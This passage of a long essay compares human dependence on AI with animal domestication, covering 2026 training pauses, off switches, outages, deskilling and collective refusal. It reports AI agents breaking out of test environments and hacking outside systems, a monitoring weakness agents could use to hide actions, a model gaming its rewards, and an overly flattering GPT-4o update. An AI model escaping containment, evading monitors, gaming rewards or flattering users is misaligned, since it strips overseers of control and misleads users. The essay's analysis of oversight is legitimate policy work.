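In practice, the two sides want much the same thing. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry distrusts the principle because its use against nuclear power and genetically modified crops has led to many deaths, but he too would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

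### What would settle it

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They want risk assessments to consider how far a whole AI system, including the software around the model, can evolve.

A population is feral only if it escapes its enclosure and keeps reproducing outside it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One reader of Boudry's essay took this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, but the escape alone did not make the agents feral.

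The clearest evidence for Müller and colleagues' view would be a population of AI systems that kept copying itself without anyone deciding it should, and in which later copies inherited differences that helped them spread. If copies found in later months were better at avoiding removal than earlier ones, blind selection would be the obvious explanation. If escaped copies usually died out, or stayed the same until somebody deleted them, Boudry's view would look more plausible.

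*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped to live in the wild, although many manage it anyway. Escaped copies of a large AI model might likewise die out, because they need expensive computers and a lot of electricity, and whoever pays for these may notice the unauthorized use. This protection will weaken if capable models become cheaper to run.

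Boudry cites evidence that successive models have scored better on alignment tests. Scores could rise because developers are making models safer, or because they are selecting models that do well on those tests. To help distinguish between these explanations, independent evaluators could keep some tests secret and make sure that no developer used them to train or choose a model. If scores on the secret tests also improved, this would be good evidence that developers were succeeding in domesticating AI.

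### When it helps to have built the keeper

Having built AI weakens people's resemblance to domesticated animals as long as they can use the control that building it gives them. If developers can find out that a model treats people badly, and can change it or decline to build another like it, the model doesn't have the discretion over people that a shepherd has over his sheep. Developers can broadly do this now, although they know less about their models than they would like.

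Humans' ability to build and train AI helps most people only indirectly, because few have much say over the next model. Sheep might similarly benefit from a landowner who can dismiss a cruel shepherd, but only if the landowner hears about the cruelty and objects to it.

Building AI can even make depending on it riskier, because a company can replace a model in months, and the new one may behave quite differently toward the people who rely on it. A flock faces less of this risk. Shepherds don't change much from one generation to the next, so an arrangement that suited the flock last year will probably suit it this year.

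If AI systems came to choose the goals of AI research, and people approved plans they couldn't assess, having built the first models would protect people much less. They would still have made their keeper, just as the old farmers had raised the son they now depended on. But that would only describe how the relationship began, so they would need some other protection.

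## Whether people can still switch AI off

People can stop an AI model because it runs on computers that somebody owns and pays to power, whereas cattle can't dismiss a farmer who neglects them. A keeper that people can dismiss has less freedom to treat them badly, so the third condition, the keeper's discretion, may not hold for AI.

But people can be unable to stop something for more than one reason. Suppose the boiler in a block of flats may be leaking carbon monoxide on a January night. The caretaker knows where the valve is, but his contract forbids him to close it without the landlord's permission. The landlord hesitates because some tenants are old and have no other heating. Closing the valve is easy, but someone needs the authority to close it, and the tenants have to be able to get through the night without heating.

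People who say that we can always pull the plug on AI are usually thinking of the valve.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, mostly after AI agents had got into outside computer systems without permission.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters in the summer wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's actions earn scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A larger run of this training restarted only on 28 August, and some smaller experimental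 runs were still on hold at the start of September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Work on products for customers continued (Fortune, 2026).

In September OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before restarting.

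In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that it paused some of its work over the summer. It stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests too. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk exercises were still waiting for a person to review them.

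Anthropic then announced a longer delay that no incident had prompted. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

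Developers can stop training a model and can sometimes undo training already done, whereas a breeder cannot undo a litter. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards, and restarted from an earlier saved copy.

However, all of these pauses delayed future models. Neither company withdrew a model that its customers were already using, and Anthropic released new ones in September and November. Because users didn't lose anything they relied on, the pauses are good evidence that the companies can stop work on a model, but very little evidence about how people who depend on AI would cope if it were switched off.

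### Who may order a stop

Ordinary staff at OpenAI now have some of the authority to stop a system. When automatic monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This seems a good rule because it has staff pause the activity when they are unsure. Under the opposite rule, a system would keep running until somebody proved it dangerous, which could take much longer than 30 minutes.

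The rule depends on the alert arriving and the switch working. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed in September. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the repairs.

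People outside the companies have much less authority, and they can't easily tell whether a pause has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to continue. The commentary accepts that the company did move something, because Anthropic had already used its prospectus to tell investors about a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

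A law could give someone else the authority to switch AI off. American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website discusses. But even a law that let an official shut AI down would not replace the services people depend on it for.

No company has authority over the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *People must remain in control of the future* says that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is one reason OpenAI wants standards that all developers share.

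### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A better test of whether a developer can take away something people depend on came a year earlier. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, released in 2024, from the choices in ChatGPT, with no overlap between the two.

Many of them protested. Some found the new model cold and curt, and others had arranged their work around the way the old one responded. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within a week they had it. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work over and had liked GPT-4o's warmth.

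OpenAI had no technical difficulty removing the model, and no one disputed its right to do so. It backed down because its customers didn't want to lose the model, though they may not have been the best judges of whether they should give it up. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering, and people will miss a model that flatters them. Hendrycks worries that people who rely on AI for company will resist switching it off, and this case makes that worry look fairly reasonable.

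OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and it kept to that date despite more protests. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

That figure probably understates the attachment, because people with free accounts could no longer choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a tenth of one per cent may be about 800,000 people.

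Still, most people had managed to give up GPT-4o, mostly by moving to its successors, which OpenAI had made warmer and easier to adjust, partly in response to the complaints. This doesn't show that they had an alternative to ChatGPT itself.

The episode also shows why an off switch can make a dependent person's position worse when someone else controls it, much as a person on a home ventilator is at risk if the electricity company can cut off the supply. People who relied on GPT-4o did not control whether it was switched off, and the protests delayed the shutdown by only six months.

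### Outages

Sometimes a service stops without anyone deciding to stop it, and people find out what they can do without it.

Claude had two outages on 13 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*, people had trouble logging in to the chatbot and to Claude Code, its programming assistant, from about 10 a.m. GMT, and Anthropic declared the problem solved two hours later. Soon after 1 p.m. both services began to fail again, and the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude, failed too. The second outage lasted two and a half hours.

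A programmer who lost Claude Code for the afternoon could write the code by hand, try a rival's assistant or do something else until it came back. A company whose product ran on Claude had fewer choices. Unless it had already prepared to switch to another model, its customers had to wait too. Microsoft's email and messaging services were also failing that day, so some people would have had trouble asking a colleague for help instead.

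AI services that look separate can fail together. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Subscribing to one as a backup for the other would not have helped them.

A month earlier, a failure at Amazon's cloud computing business had disrupted banks, games and messaging apps for much of a day. The American company Eight Sleep sells mattress covers that heat and cool the sleeper through an internet service, and during the outage some customers couldn't change the temperature or lower the raised end of the bed. Soon after the outage, the company's engineers built a way to control the bed from a nearby phone without the internet.

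Small failures are common enough to give people some practice at doing without AI. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down* cites a monitoring service that counted more than 100 incidents involving ChatGPT between mid-August and mid-November 2026, many of them presumably minor. One outage lasted about ten hours. In another incident, the chatbot still answered questions, but some users couldn't get it to create or read files.

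These episodes probably make going without AI look easier than it would be. People expect the service to return, so they postpone tasks that need it. If AI were gone for good, they would have to do those tasks without it or give them up.

### When stopping no longer pays

A made-up example shows how people can keep a working switch and lose the use of it. Suppose that an office worries about its AI system, and that there is one chance in ten that the system will do harm costing 100. The expected harm is 10. Stopping the system avoids this harm, but the office then has to go without it. Stopping pays only if

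*pL* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is how bad the harm would be, and *C* is the cost of going without. The table keeps the expected harm at 10 while the office comes to depend on the system.

| The office's situation | Cost of going without | Gain from stopping | Chance of harm needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trying the system out | 2 | 8 | 2% |
| It uses the system every day | 6 | 4 | 6% |
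| It has stopped training staff to work without it | 12 | −2 | 12% |
| Nobody left on the staff can do the work | 25 | −15 | 25% |

The off switch works equally well in every row, and the system is no safer in the last row than in the first. But a manager who turned the system off in the last row would be making a mistake, at least by this calculation.

The last column may matter more in practice, because people seldom know the chance of harm. At first, the office can justify stopping if it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that something will go badly wrong. Later it needs to be at least 25 per cent sure, so it will keep going despite warnings that would once have made it stop.

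The cost of leaving also limits how badly a supplier can treat its customers. If the supplier knows that doing without the system would cost the office 25, it can raise the price or let the service get worse by almost that much before leaving becomes worthwhile. In the first row, the limit is only 2. Being able to switch the system off therefore limits the keeper's discretion, but less so as people need the system more and lose their alternatives.

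The office will stop even less often if other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose the expected harm is 10, and only 3 of that falls on the office. If the office would lose more than 3 but less than 10 by going without AI, stopping would leave it worse off, even though everyone together would gain.

Keeping an alternative to AI changes the result. Suppose that by spending 1 a year on training and paper records, the office could reduce its loss from going without AI from 25 to 6. In a scare like the one above, it would then stop using AI and lose 6, rather than carry on with an expected loss of 10. The alternative saves 4 each time, so it is worth the spending if such scares come more than once every four years. An office that has never had one may doubt that the spending is worthwhile.

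Pausing also sets developers back more than it used to. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If that is right, a six-week delay now means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

### Whether people lose the skill

How much harder it becomes to switch AI off depends partly on *deskilling*, which is when people lose an ability because they let a machine do the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

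In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that began using such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used the tool, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

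Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers suggest that the doctors had become less attentive and less motivated when working without the tool.

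That may be true, but the study can't establish it, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients were also different people. Even with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Most randomised trials have found that such tools raise the detection rate. Either the doctors had got worse so quickly that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered the rate in the second period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

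A newer study had a stronger design but looked at a different problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. They randomly chose which programmers could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

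How the programmers used the assistant seems to have mattered, since those who asked it to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so perhaps the more curious ones both asked for explanations and remembered more. The experiment was also small, and a quiz taken the same day can't show what anyone would know a year later.

These programmers had never learned the skill, which may be more dangerous than losing it. An experienced doctor who gets rusty can probably recover with practice. But if new doctors train with the tool from the start, a hospital could eventually have nobody who knows how to work without it, even if detection rates never fall.

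### Going feral and learning again

Much of domesticated animals' dependence on people is genetic. In 2015 people near Canberra found a merino sheep, later named Chris, that had wandered alone for years. He was carrying more than 40 kilograms of wool and could hardly walk. He could not have learned to shed it. The feral Soay sheep of St Kilda survive without a shepherd partly because they shed their fleece each year.

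Some domestic populations go feral successfully, as pigs have on several continents. But a population can succeed even if most of the animals that escape die. Those that find food and avoid predators reproduce, and after some generations their descendants manage fairly well. If recovering from dependence on AI meant that many people died in the same way, few would consider it an acceptable alternative.

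People have a much better method, because they can teach one another. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of worries that an enemy could interfere with the satellites. The textbooks still existed, and so did people who could teach it, because the academy that trains officers for American merchant ships had never dropped the subject.

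Relearning a skill is harder when nobody has kept the knowledge. Around 2000 the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its ageing nuclear warheads. It had stopped production about a decade earlier, most of the experts had retired or left, and they had kept few records. Engineers took years and spent tens of millions of dollars to make it again. Their first attempts failed partly because modern methods removed an impurity that the material needed, which the original workers hadn't recorded because they didn't know it was needed.

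Human dependence on AI therefore stays easier to reverse than a sheep's dependence on people only as long as somebody still practises the skills that AI has taken over. Hospitals could preserve these skills by having doctors do some examinations without AI and teaching trainees to work that way first. Airlines already make pilots practise flying by hand in simulators.

Relearning is slow, however, and decisions to stop are often urgent. A doctor needs hundreds of supervised colonoscopies to become competent, while OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days. If a hospital discovered that its AI system was missing cancers, it could switch the system off the same day, but its doctors would have to treat the next day's patients with whatever skills they had kept.

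## Whether people chose AI in a way animals did not

Unlike goats, which never decided to live with goatherds, a hospital that depends on an AI system decided to buy it. This seems reassuring, because people can usually look into something before choosing it and give it up if they regret it.

Some animals, though, played a considerable part in their own domestication. And people may each choose to use AI for a good reason without anyone choosing the dependence that results.

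### Cats, goats and horses

Archaeologists describe three main routes to domestication, which differ in how much people intended it. According to *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs* (Lecocq and Toomey, 2021), some animals began living around people without any human plan, and the tamest of them formed closer relationships with people. Hunters trying to secure their meat supply began herding other species. People deliberately captured the rest, often for transport.

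Cats took the first route. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* dates the start to about 10,000 years ago in the Near East, where stored grain attracted mice, which presumably attracted wildcats. A cat that could tolerate people probably ate better than one that fled, and farmers had little reason to chase it away. Wolves may have become dogs in a similar way, by scavenging around camps.

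Goats played a much smaller part in their own domestication. *Herded and hunted goat genomes from the dawn of domestication* (Daly, Mattiangeli and colleagues, 2021) compared goat bones from several ancient settlements in the Zagros Mountains of western Iran. At Asiab, which people occupied before 9300 BC, nearly 70 per cent of the goats were over four years old when they died, and most were male. Hunters who want meat target large adult males. At Ganj Dareh, more than a thousand years later, only about a fifth of the goats lived past four. The villagers killed most of the males before they were two and a half but kept most of the females longer, as herders in the region still do, because a herd needs many females and few males.

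The goats at Ganj Dareh still had the large bodies and curved horns of wild goats, but their DNA had begun to differ. Of 15 goats from there and a village about 75 km away, 13 belonged to a group related to later domestic goats. The other two were closer to wild goats, and the villagers had probably hunted them. Little in this evidence suggests that the goats chose domestication.

Horses are the usual example of deliberate capture, although researchers disagree about when it happened. In *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024) analysed 475 ancient horse genomes and found that from about 2200 BC the ancestors of modern horses mated with close relatives and reproduced at younger ages, which suggests that people controlled their breeding. These horses then replaced nearly every other kind across Eurasia.

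Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, reply that people were milking and riding horses many centuries earlier, but on either account people took control of the horses. Their evidence includes horse milk proteins on the teeth of two people from the steppe, and skeletons with the kind of wear riding causes. They are partly defending their own earlier findings, but Librado and colleagues also detected signs of horse husbandry in Kazakhstan around 3500 BC.

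A species can also move from one route to domestication to another. *The origins of the domesticate brown rat* describes how people in Europe and North America caught rats that already lived off human settlements and bred them in captivity. It notes that when domestication begins with animals approaching people, it ordinarily ends with people intervening directly. Laboratory rats are confined to cages, even though they descend from rats that fed on human rubbish and could leave whenever they liked.

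Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?*, compared 65 species of hoofed mammals to see which traits were associated with domestication. Body size, living in groups and a varied diet made no clear difference. Species prone to capture myopathy, in which being chased or handled severely damages an animal's muscles and heart, were less likely to have become domesticated. Zebras, unlike horses, are prone to it.

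The result is tentative because the whole model explained only about a fifth of the variation, and its scale ranked horses above sheep only because people had domesticated horses in fewer stages. But if a zebra's panic counts as a refusal, zebras refused effectively without having to decide to.

### A fish that keeps shrimps

No one recorded how the first cats came to live in villages, so the early steps of their domestication are mostly guesswork. Brooker, Casey and colleagues (2020) studied a similar process as it was happening, in *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism*. The longfin damselfish of the Caribbean tends a patch of algae, eats from it and chases other fish away. Swarms of tiny mysid shrimps, averaging about 500, hover over some of these patches during the day, leave at night and return in the morning.

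The researchers first tested what attracted the shrimps by putting them one at a time into a channel with plain seawater flowing down one side and scented seawater down the other. The shrimps preferred water that had held a longfin damselfish and avoided water that had held a predator. The smell of the algae made no difference, so the shrimps seem to have been attracted to the fish rather than its farm.

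Next the researchers tested whether the damselfish protected the shrimps. They placed clear bags holding 150 live shrimps on the reef, and predators attacked the bags more often outside the farms than inside. In another experiment, a diver used a pole to keep the damselfish from defending its patch for five minutes, and attacks on the swarm rose sharply. Attacks hardly changed when the diver made similar movements but left the fish free to defend the patch.

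The fish seem to benefit too. Those with shrimps spent more effort chasing intruders and took fewer bites of food, but they had heavier livers for their size, a sign of stored energy. The shrimps' waste probably fertilises the algae. Damselfish eat small invertebrates, but in 15 hours of watching, the researchers saw only three suspected attempts to eat the shrimps.

This is good evidence that one species can come to shelter another without either planning it, but weaker evidence of domestication. Brooker and colleagues call the relationship primitive. Some of the fish might have been fatter for another reason, although the shrimps showed no preference between the smells of fish with and without swarms. The researchers didn't look for genetic or bodily changes, which Spengler and colleagues' definition requires, and nothing suggests that a damselfish decides which shrimps breed.

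Some biologists think domestication by humans differs in kind from domestication by other species, such as ants that farm fungi. *Unlocking the origins and biology of domestic animals using ancient DNA* argues that the human kind required "intentionality and conscious planning", which the ants lack. That description fits the domestication of horses well but fits that of the first cats poorly. It may also fit most animals later, once people began choosing which ones bred.

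The damselfish case also shows that a creature can become dependent by doing very little. Each shrimp only followed a smell to a safer place. Brooker and colleagues found no swarms on the reef away from damselfish, so the shrimps probably couldn't survive there without them.

### Whether the animals agreed to it

In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the American journalist Stephen Budiansky argued that animals had made something like a bargain, giving up some of their wild defences in return for food and protection. He thought this was a successful strategy at a time when many wild species were dying out. *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a review of the book in *First Things*, agreed that it was "hardly a disaster" that domesticated species can no longer survive without people.

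In *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, the philosopher Clare Palmer (1997) quotes Budiansky's claim that "animals chose us as much as we chose them" and tests this idea of a bargain against theories of the social contract, which philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes used to justify the state. In Hobbes's version, people leave a dangerous state of nature and give up some freedom to a ruler who protects them. Everyone gains, and the parties are free and equal individuals who understand what they are agreeing to.

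Domestication resembles a social contract in that animals moved from the wild into human society and lost some freedom. They may have lost more than any social contract requires, because breeding can leave an animal unable to live in the wild. But the comparison fails because animals did not understand the terms or consent to them, and they were never their keepers' equals.

Palmer considers the reply that consent can be tacit. John Locke thought that people who accept the benefits of a society have in effect agreed to it, and a cat that eats the farmer's mice has accepted a benefit. Philosophers dispute whether accepting benefits amounts to consent even for humans. Palmer worries more that talk of a contract can make domination look legitimate. Hobbes allowed a subject to disobey a ruler who ordered him to die, because the agreement was meant to protect him, but a lamb seems unable to use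 such a right.

I think that Palmer is right and that Budiansky's word "chose" covers several things that can occur separately. A wildcat that walked up to a granary was approaching food, but it didn't agree to anything and couldn't have foreseen that people would breed some of its descendants into Persian cats.

A species' success does not mean that its members are better off. More than 20 billion chickens are alive, far more than there would be without farms, but most of those raised for meat live only a few weeks.

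To consent to an arrangement, someone must know roughly what it involves and be able to refuse it. People can do this and animals can't. But people, like animals, can also approach something useful and benefit from it without consenting to where it leads.

### What a user agrees to

Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has chosen to use AI in a way that goats did not choose domestication, since she could have used a guidebook instead. But she has agreed only to get help with a holiday, not to live in a world where travel agents have closed and guidebooks are out of date.

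Other people haven't agreed even to that much. A job applicant usually can't decide whether the employer's software reads the application before a person does, or instead of one.

Surveys suggest that many people are willing to use AI but unhappy about how it is spreading. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 randomly recruited American adults. Nearly three quarters said they would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

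Those answers don't contradict each other, but they come from one country and are more than a year old. It is also easy for people to tell a pollster they want more control when the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up for it.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues avoided this problem by using real money in an experiment on social media. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was $59. But the average student would *pay* $28 to have all the students, themselves included, give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10.

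Many of the students used TikTok because the others did, so the number of accounts didn't show that they were glad it existed. Using a chatbot is less social than using TikTok, so the effect may be smaller, but people who avoid AI can still fall behind classmates or colleagues who use it.

### How sensible choices add up

Suppose that every translator in a city earns 10 (in whatever units), and that using AI lets a translator take on enough extra work to earn another 3. Cheaper translation also pushes prices down, and if everyone used AI, this would take 5 off everybody's income. If a share *x* of the translators use AI, the earnings are

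13 − 5*x* for a translator who uses it

10 − 5*x* for one who doesn't

Using AI is worth 3 more whatever the others do, so each translator has a good reason to start. When all of them have started, they earn 8 each, which is less than they earned before. A translator who gave up AI alone would earn 5. Nobody made a mistake, and nobody chose the result. (Their customers get cheaper translations, so the city as a whole may be better off. The example is about whether the translators chose their position.)

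At this stage the translators could still return to earning 10 by agreeing to stop together. But suppose after some years they have got so used to correcting machine translations that they would earn only 7 without AI, even if everyone else gave it up too. An agreement to stop would then cost each of them 1, so they would vote against it, and rightly as far as their own interests go.

If everyone stopped using AI, new translators who had learned to work without it could still earn 10. The people who would benefit from stopping are therefore mostly students and children, who can't vote in the translators' association.

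### Companies that can't stop alone

AI companies say they are in much the same position as the translators. Anthropic once promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards weren't good enough. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The usual argument for such a change is that if the careful companies stop, the careless ones will build the most powerful systems.

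This argument has some merit, but a promise to pause that lapses under competition is least likely to hold when competition is intense, which may be when a pause is most needed. The argument is also convenient for the company, since outsiders can't easily check how little room it has to pause. The training pauses of 2026 suggest that it has some, though they lasted only weeks.

A rule can help even people who would not follow it on their own. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1973 with ice hockey players, most of whom then played without helmets. A player who wore one would see slightly less well than his opponents and might look timid, so he went without, even if he thought the league should make everybody wear one. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players, so none of them could gain an advantage over the others by playing without one.

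A few companies build the most capable AI systems, so they ought to find it easier to agree than all the translators in a city would. But each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping to the agreement, and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce. They would probably need a government to make the rule, or at least to permit their agreement.

### Whether a society can refuse

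Governments have sometimes turned down a technology even after paying for it. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum on the plant in November 1978. Just over half of voters opposed it, and the reactor never started. Austrians could debate the plant, vote on it and live with the result, which is about as close as a whole society comes to choosing whether to use a technology.

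Most countries haven't made a decision of that kind about AI, and the American government has made one in the other direction. In February 2025 the vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the government was still unwilling to slow the industry in 2026. American voters chose this policy collectively only in a loose sense, by electing the government, because an election settles many questions at once and few people in 2024 can have voted mainly on AI.

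Governments also compete over AI. American officials worry that China will overtake the United States if they slow AI down, and Chinese officials presumably have the same worry about the United States. This makes it hard for either country to stop developing military AI unless the other does too. Austria, by contrast, could give up nuclear power on its own because it had plenty of rivers to dam, and a reactor in a neighbouring country didn't make Austrian power stations work less well.

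International competition matters much less for many other uses of AI. A country could keep AI out of its primary schools, or require a person to decide every claim for disability benefit, whatever China did. A politician who says that competition makes such rules impossible is probably mistaken.

### What the next generation inherits

A goat born into a herd at Ganj Dareh had no other way of life to go back to, though its ancestors had lived wild. The descendants of the first wheat farmers were in much the same position once there were too many of them to live by foraging.

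Children who grow up with AI will inherit whatever arrangements their parents have made, including the loss of any skills their parents let go. Palmer borrows the philosopher Jean Hampton's point that even if people long ago had signed a social contract, this wouldn't explain why it should bind anyone alive today. Similarly, even if every adult in 2026 had freely agreed to depend on AI, it would be odd to say that a child born in 2040 had chosen it.

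People have probably changed their descendants before without meaning to. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* proposes that humans may have domesticated themselves through "political selection". Members of a group try to make it run the way they want, and over many generations their actions affect which kinds of people become common.

The main example comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work on hunter-gatherers. When one man tried to dominate a band, the others joined forces against him. They might mock him, drive him out or, in extreme cases, kill him. If this went on for thousands of generations, domineering people would have left fewer children, and others would have been less inclined to imitate them. The members of the band only wanted to be rid of a bully, but they may have bred gentler human beings without meaning to.

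Darwin mentioned only one deliberate attempt to breed people. Frederick William I of Prussia wanted a regiment of very tall soldiers, so he forced tall men to join it and tall women to marry them. The scheme was too small and too brief to make any real difference to the population.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks that executions made people much less aggressive, although he admits that nobody can measure how often prehistoric bands punished bullies. Some of the change may also have been cultural rather than genetic. The idea is still plausible, and it doesn't require any foresight. If it is right, people can alter what later generations are like just by wanting the same thing for long enough. Boehm's hunter-gatherers wanted to live without bullies, and people who use AI mostly want to save time and trouble, which is also a lasting wish.

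### Refusing together

Whether people chose AI matters in two ways, and it is easy to confuse them.

Nobody can blame a sheep for needing a shepherd, but people can fairly ask who made them dependent on AI and whether they ought to have known better. Most of the responsibility for that dependence seems to lie with those who had the most choice. A company that deliberately made its product hard to leave is more responsible than a translator who used it because everyone else did.

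An AI company may argue that its customers agreed to its terms. Palmer warns about this use of contracts. It can leave people worse off than animals in one respect, because it is harder to complain about an arrangement one has apparently accepted. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone who benefits from domestication owes something to the animals it has made dependent, or only those who have taken on a particular animal. A similar disagreement could arise over whether anyone owes help to people who depend on AI, and their agreement to the terms could be used as evidence against them.

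Whether choice protects people depends on how much they would lose by refusing AI. Someone who could give up a chatbot tomorrow and lose only a little time still has an alternative, and is in no danger of becoming as dependent as a silkworm. But a translator who would lose half her income can't protect herself by refusing on her own, even if she is free to do so.

Old Order Amish communities in North America decide together which machines to allow. Many keep the telephone out of the house but share one in a shed by the road. A family that gave up its telephone in an ordinary suburb would miss much of what went on, but an Amish family doesn't, because its neighbours have given theirs up too. Young people also decide as adults whether to join the church, so each generation has something like its own choice, although those who leave can lose much of their contact with their family.

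Few people would want to live that way, and the Amish still sell furniture to customers who have telephones. Their example suggests that a group can preserve an alternative that its members could not preserve separately, though it doesn't show that a whole country could do so, let alone several rival countries. Boehm's hunter-gatherers also acted together when they faced a man none of them could have stopped alone. They had to act while the group was still stronger than he was, and they had to be able to count on one another.

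## What follows from AI learning from human data

People deciding how far to rely on AI may well discuss it with AI, whereas a band of hunter-gatherers that wanted to get rid of a bully could discuss it out of his hearing. The AI systems also learned to converse from human writing. Domestication has no parallel to this, because farmers did not learn to think from their cattle.

Some people find this difference reassuring because a model trained on human writing already has human concepts, including welfare and harm, and developers can then train it to act on them. Others worry that such a model has also learned what people fall for, and that training it on people's approval rewards it for pleasing them.

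### Concepts that no dog inherits

The reassuring conclusion starts from the fact that breeding can't give a dog an idea of a good companion. Breeding gives the dog separate tendencies that made its ancestors pleasant to live with, such as staying calm around children. In a situation no breeder thought of, the dog has only those tendencies and its own experience to go on.

A language model can explain what a good companion is, because people have written about it at length. It can also usually tell whether a character in a story is being helped or exploited, because predicting the next sentence often depends on the difference. Defenders of training think developers can link a model's behaviour to concepts like these. If a user writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television, a model can recognise a likely delusion, and training can make it gently question the belief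 rather than help him decode the messages. Developers don't have to list every possible delusion, because the model already groups them together.

In the insecure-code experiments, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples changed its answers to unrelated questions, presumably because the model already had a general idea of a malicious assistant. If training can link a model's behaviour to a general idea of malice, it can probably link it to a general idea of kindness too.

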